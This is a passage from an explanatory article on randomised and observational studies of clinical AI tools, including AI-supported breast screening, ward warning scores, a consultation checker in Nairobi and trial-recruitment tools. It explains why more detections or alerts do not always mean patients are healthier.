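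News reports often present an intermediate result as if it showed that patients did better. Randomised trials are the best protection against this mistake, though most of them measure only some of the steps from flagging a patient to the patient's outcome.

### Breast screening in Sweden

MASAI, the largest of these trials, randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two readers still reviewed each examination that scored 10, and one reader reviewed each of the rest, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

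*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group, and that radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI. This is strong evidence that screening with AI finds more cancers. Whether the women were better off depends partly on interval cancers, which come to light after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due.

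*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (about 82 women) and 1.76 without it (about 93). The ratio is 0.88, with a 95% range from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and AI narrowly passed that test. ecancer used the same ratio to say that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. The trial doesn't establish that, because the true effect could be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

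The two results also differ in size. Radiologists using AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only 0.2 fewer were found afterwards, or about 0.6 fewer at the favourable end of the range. So most of the extra cancers would not have been found before the next screening. Some would have been caught then, perhaps at a worse stage, and some might never have caused trouble. The European panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is encouraging, but a slow-growing tumour that would never have done harm can look the same.

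The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% is less independent support than it appears, because sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, and finding harmless ones raises it too. It would still have reached about 78% if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the worrying kinds, such as larger tumours (38 against 48), which is a better sign, although Gommers and colleagues present these counts only as description.

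The trial also counted needless tests, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sánchez reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists recalled 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it, and the false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. The trial can't separate the effect of the marks on the images from the effect of deciding who gets a second reader. Its cancer counts also don't show whether fewer women die.

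### A warning score based on nurses' notes

CONCERN is a score that uses what nurses record about their patients to estimate who is likely to deteriorate. NEJM Journal Watch reports that investigators randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two American health systems, with about 60,000 admissions, to have the score or go without. In the units with the score, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others. That is one fewer death for every 250 admissions, and stays were also shorter.

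This trial is the best evidence that any tool of this kind makes patients healthier, and the effect is surprisingly large: deaths were 42% lower. If the score gave useful warning of 80% of the deaths that would otherwise have happened, staff must have prevented more than half of those, yet many people who die in hospital have illnesses that nobody can reverse. Part of the difference in deaths may come from differences between wards, because the investigators randomised 74 units rather than 60,000 individual patients, and a few units with many dying patients can shift an average. Staff also knew whether they had the score, and those who did may have watched all their patients more closely.

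Patients with low scores remained on the ward under the same nurses, so any the tool missed still received ordinary observation. Measuring deaths and length of stay wouldn't reveal needless calls or tests. A second trial of similar size would be very useful.

### An AI checker in Nairobi

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Nairobi that found no clear benefit to patients from an AI tool. Kim (2026) covered the trial for NPR in July 2026, in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. GPT-4o read what the officer typed and showed a green, yellow or red light with advice. The tool is similar to a candidate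 list, but it picks out consultations that may have gone wrong, and every patient saw an officer whatever the light showed.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency or higher-level care, and harms such as death or a missed diagnosis. It happened to 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

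Adjusting for differences between officers and clinics reversed the direction of the result. The odds of failure were then 23% lower with the tool, with a range from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment was reasonable because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while another supplied 90 and 585, so the raw totals partly reflect differences between clinics. But the adjusted estimate is weak evidence of a benefit, because its direction depends on the adjustment and its range includes no effect.

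The trial was also too small to detect a modest effect. Its planners aimed to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Agweyu and colleagues put the plausible effect between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. They estimate that detecting modest differences in events as rare as hospital stays and deaths would take over 100,000 patients.

When physicians reviewed 2,000 consultations, notes written with the tool had 74% higher odds of being rated as having an appropriate diagnosis and 71% higher odds of being rated as having an appropriate treatment plan. These ratings may overstate the improvement in care, since officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the note. Correct antibiotic use, malaria prescribing, and the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure didn't clearly differ with and without the tool. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents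 a patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run.

Officers also often didn't follow the advice fully. The reviewers examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92%. Officers followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the reviewers thought the officer's response was justified in only 28%. If the reviewers were right, the tool often gave good advice that didn't change what happened to the patient.

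Some explanations are less discouraging. The clinics belong to a network that already audits its clinicians, which leaves less to improve. Officers in different groups worked in the same buildings and could have picked up each other's habits. Three in five patients had infections or fevers, many of which clear up whatever the officer prescribes.

In the trial, 14 patients in the group with the tool and 17 in the group without it died or were admitted to hospital. Reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. The paper's abstract describes the tool as safe, but according to the discussion section, the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

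### Finding people for a heart failure trial

RECTIFIER is a language model tool that reads notes to find candidates for research. Ozan Unlu and colleagues at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts tested it in a randomised comparison, published as a research letter in *JAMA* in February 2025. They screened 2,242 patients with the tool and 2,234 by hand, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mass General Brigham tool streamlines heart trial enrollment*. Screening identified 20.4% of the first group (about 457 people) and 12.7% of the second (about 284) as eligible, according to Journal for Clinical Studies' *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination*. MedPath reports that the enrolment rate doubled.

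Patients were assigned to the groups at random, so both groups should have contained about the same share of eligible patients. Staff working by hand had therefore missed, or not yet reached, more than a third of the patients they would have found with the tool.

Staff had probably not yet reached most of the additional eligible patients. In an earlier study of past cases, Unlu, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Enabled Generative Pre-Trained Transformer 4 (GPT-4) Performance*, reported a sensitivity of 92.3% for the tool and 90.1% for study staff. That two-point gap is too small to explain finding 60% more eligible patients, but faster reading can explain it. The comparison is rough, because 77% of the patients in the earlier study were eligible, and staff may miss more when eligible patients are scarcer. News reports make the two studies easy to confuse. Solomon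 (2024), in *AI Screens Patients for Clinical Trials With Greater Accuracy Than Staff*, describes the earlier study, which measured accuracy and did not enroll patients.

POZ notes that people still screened each patient before declaring them eligible. Patients the tool wrongly rejects miss a place in the trial but keep their ordinary care. The heart failure trial compares two ways of managing patients' medicines remotely, so joining it might well have improved their treatment. The screening comparison measured enrolment, so it doesn't show whether treatment improved.

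A smaller study, *Translating evidence into practice*, had a similar result but is much weaker evidence. It compared another tool, TrialGPT, with manual screening on 55 patients, of whom 11 were eligible. The tool found nine of the eligible patients and wrongly selected three others, while staff found four and wrongly selected one, so the tool's advantage was only five patients.

### Alerts that summon a team

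The most widely reported result from outside randomised trials concerns the Epic Deterioration Index, a score built into the records system of many American hospitals. RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey set it up in 11 hospitals to alert rapid response teams, the critical care staff who go to patients getting worse on ordinary wards. Thomas Nahass and colleagues published the results in *NEJM AI* in July 2026. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that, among 23,132 high-risk patients, the share of stays in which teams were called rose from 25.3% to 37.5% after the alerts began, and deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6%.

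Pennic (2026) writes in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* that the system cut mortality by 18%. That figure is the fall in the risk-adjusted odds of death, which are the number of patients who die divided by the number who survive. An 18% fall in the odds lowers a death rate of 23.1% to about 19.8%, a relative fall of 14%. The unadjusted odds fell by 24%, so about a quarter of the apparent improvement came from differences between the patients in the before and after groups.

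The extra team visits alone are unlikely to explain even the adjusted fall in deaths. Teams saw about 12 more of every 100 high-risk patients, and about 3 fewer died. If the visits alone were responsible, one death would have been prevented for about every four extra patients seen. Teams may also have reached other patients sooner, which the visit count doesn't show. But the hospitals trained staff and raised awareness at the same time, and the researchers credit the combination of changes. Care may also have been improving anyway.

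The definition of "high-risk" could also explain some of the fall in the group's death rate. A patient joins the group when the score passes 60, and the score depends on what staff record. If training led nurses to take vital signs more often, the system could have picked up brief bad readings in people who were not very ill. Adding those people would lower the group's death rate without saving anyone. Deaths among all inpatients would be a better test. Becker's Hospital Review earlier reported the health system's claim of a 15% fall in inpatient mortality within six months, but that is also a comparison with an earlier period.

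The headline figures exclude patients below the threshold, who got ordinary ward care. The study did measure one likely harm, unnecessary transfers to intensive care, which did not rise significantly.

An older study raises doubts about how much of this needs AI. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) describes monitors on two British ward areas that sent abnormal vital signs straight to the response team, without machine learning. Notifications rose from 405 to 524, and more of them led to fluids, antibiotics or drugs to open the airways. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%), a similar relative fall to the one in New Jersey. Either most of the benefit comes from calling the team automatically, or before-and-after studies tend to overstate the benefit of whatever the hospital has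 just installed.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) used records from 9,938 patients at one academic hospital and compared those with Epic scores just above the alert threshold with those just below it. The two groups should be nearly alike apart from the alert, so changes over time can't explain a difference between them. The alert was associated with a fall of 10.4 percentage points in a combined outcome of team calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests.

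The result applies only to patients near the threshold, and two of its three components are decisions by staff. Fewer team calls counted as success here, whereas in New Jersey more calls were a sign that the system worked. Both readings are defensible, since an early bedside conversation can make a later emergency call unnecessary. The number of calls therefore can't serve as a measure of health.

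### Emergency triage

AI also helps nurses in some emergency departments sort arriving patients by urgency. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the economics of one such tool, TriageGO, at several American sites. Levin and Steinhart work for Danaher, which makes TriageGO. Savings can come from moving patients through the department faster, so they are not evidence that patients are healthier.

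Comparing outcomes before and after such a tool is introduced can also mislead. If nurses move some mildly ill people from the middle category to the least urgent one, the patients left in the middle are sicker on average, so their outcomes look worse even though nobody's care has changed. A fair comparison has to include everyone who arrives, including people the tool rated as low risk, and allow for changes in staffing and crowding.

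### When a simple score does nearly as well

A more complicated tool may find few patients whom a simpler one would miss. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* of 2,080,765 hospital encounters in Denmark. The researchers compared two tools for identifying patients who would die within 24 hours. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) adds up points for abnormal vital signs, while the machine learning model also used laboratory results and medical history.

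| Patients | Extra correct identifications per 10,000 with the complex model |
|---|---|
| Everyone | at most 1.9 |
| Low risk (NEWS of 0 to 4) | 0.9 |
| High risk (NEWS of 7 or more) | 78.1 |

A rate of 1.9 per 10,000 comes to about 400 patients across all 15 hospitals in five years, or roughly five per hospital per year. Many of them probably could not have been saved by then.

The headline on Yesil's summary overstates the study's findings. The study used old records and did not affect the care of patients in either group. Danish staff were already acting on NEWS in the years those records cover, so successful treatment could make a correct high score look like a false alarm. The researchers reweighted the data to allow for this, but they could correct only for recorded treatment.

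Patients can also benefit from a tool that is less accurate than others. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six warning scores at seven hospitals in Connecticut, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic deterioration index falls short* reports that Epic's was among those that performed disappointingly. Yet in New Jersey, use of Epic's score accompanied a fall in deaths. If that fall was real, it came mainly from how the hospitals responded to the alerts.

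### Why accurate tools can leave outcomes unchanged

Suppose a tool finds 25 more of every 100 eligible patients than the hospital found before. Five of the 25 flags come too late to matter, staff have time for 12 of the remaining 20, and the treatment prevents harm in one patient in ten. The tool then helps about 1.2 patients. Improving it to find 30 more instead of 25 would not help any more patients, because staff have time for only 12. Giving staff time for all 20 would raise the number helped to 2.

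These tools sometimes flag patients whom clinicians would have found anyway. *Performance across different versions* compared old and new releases of the software used in MASAI on past Norwegian mammograms. The new release gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share stayed at about 45% for interval cancers, which screening had missed. The new release was more accurate on these mammograms, but radiologists had already found most of the additional cancers it flagged.

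A flag can also come too late to act on, especially from tools that predict death within a day. The next large trial, a study of 150,000 patients that began in February 2026, won't settle whether earlier warnings save lives. Its main outcome, according to the trial directory Syfrah, is how soon staff check vital signs after a risk score rises, so a good result would show only that staff act faster.

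A hospital that is short of staff time can at least avoid wasting it. RWJBarnabas blocked alerts for patients already receiving intensive care or comfort care, and for those who had set off a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours. In other services, the shortage is at a later step in care. This was probably the case in the LungIMPACT trial, where reading flagged chest X-rays first didn't lead to earlier CT scans.

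Finding patients whose condition is irreversible can still be worthwhile, but counting deaths won't reveal the benefit. On the British wards, the number of patients with an order not to attempt resuscitation rose from 99 to 135 after the monitors arrived. If those orders reflected what patients wanted, they were a benefit. A hospital that uses a tool to find patients for palliative care should judge the tool by whether those patients got the care they wanted.

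The table gives the best evidence for each type of tool. A dash means that none of the studies described so far measured the result.

| Type of tool | More candidates found | Faster action | Changed treatment | Better health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography with AI support | Randomised: 6.4 cancers per 1,000, up from 5.0 | — | — | Randomised: interval cancers no more common, and not clearly rarer |
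| Warning scores on hospital wards | Past records: few extra patients beyond NEWS, except at high risk | Before and after: more team calls | Before and after, without AI: more fluids and antibiotics | Randomised: deaths of 0.55% against 0.95% |
| Search for trial candidates | Randomised: 20.4% identified as eligible against 12.7% | Randomised: quicker eligibility decisions | Randomised: enrolment doubled, effect on care unknown | — |
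| Checker for clinic consultations | Randomised: better diagnoses in the notes | Randomised: consultations no shorter | Randomised: little change in prescribing | Randomised: no clear difference |
| Reordering a queue of scans | — | Mixed: some reports sooner, but no earlier CT scan in a randomised trial | — | — |
| List of surgical patients for a hospitalist | Past charts: 91% found by the tool, 55% by physicians | — | No comparison group: half of confirmed candidates seen | — |
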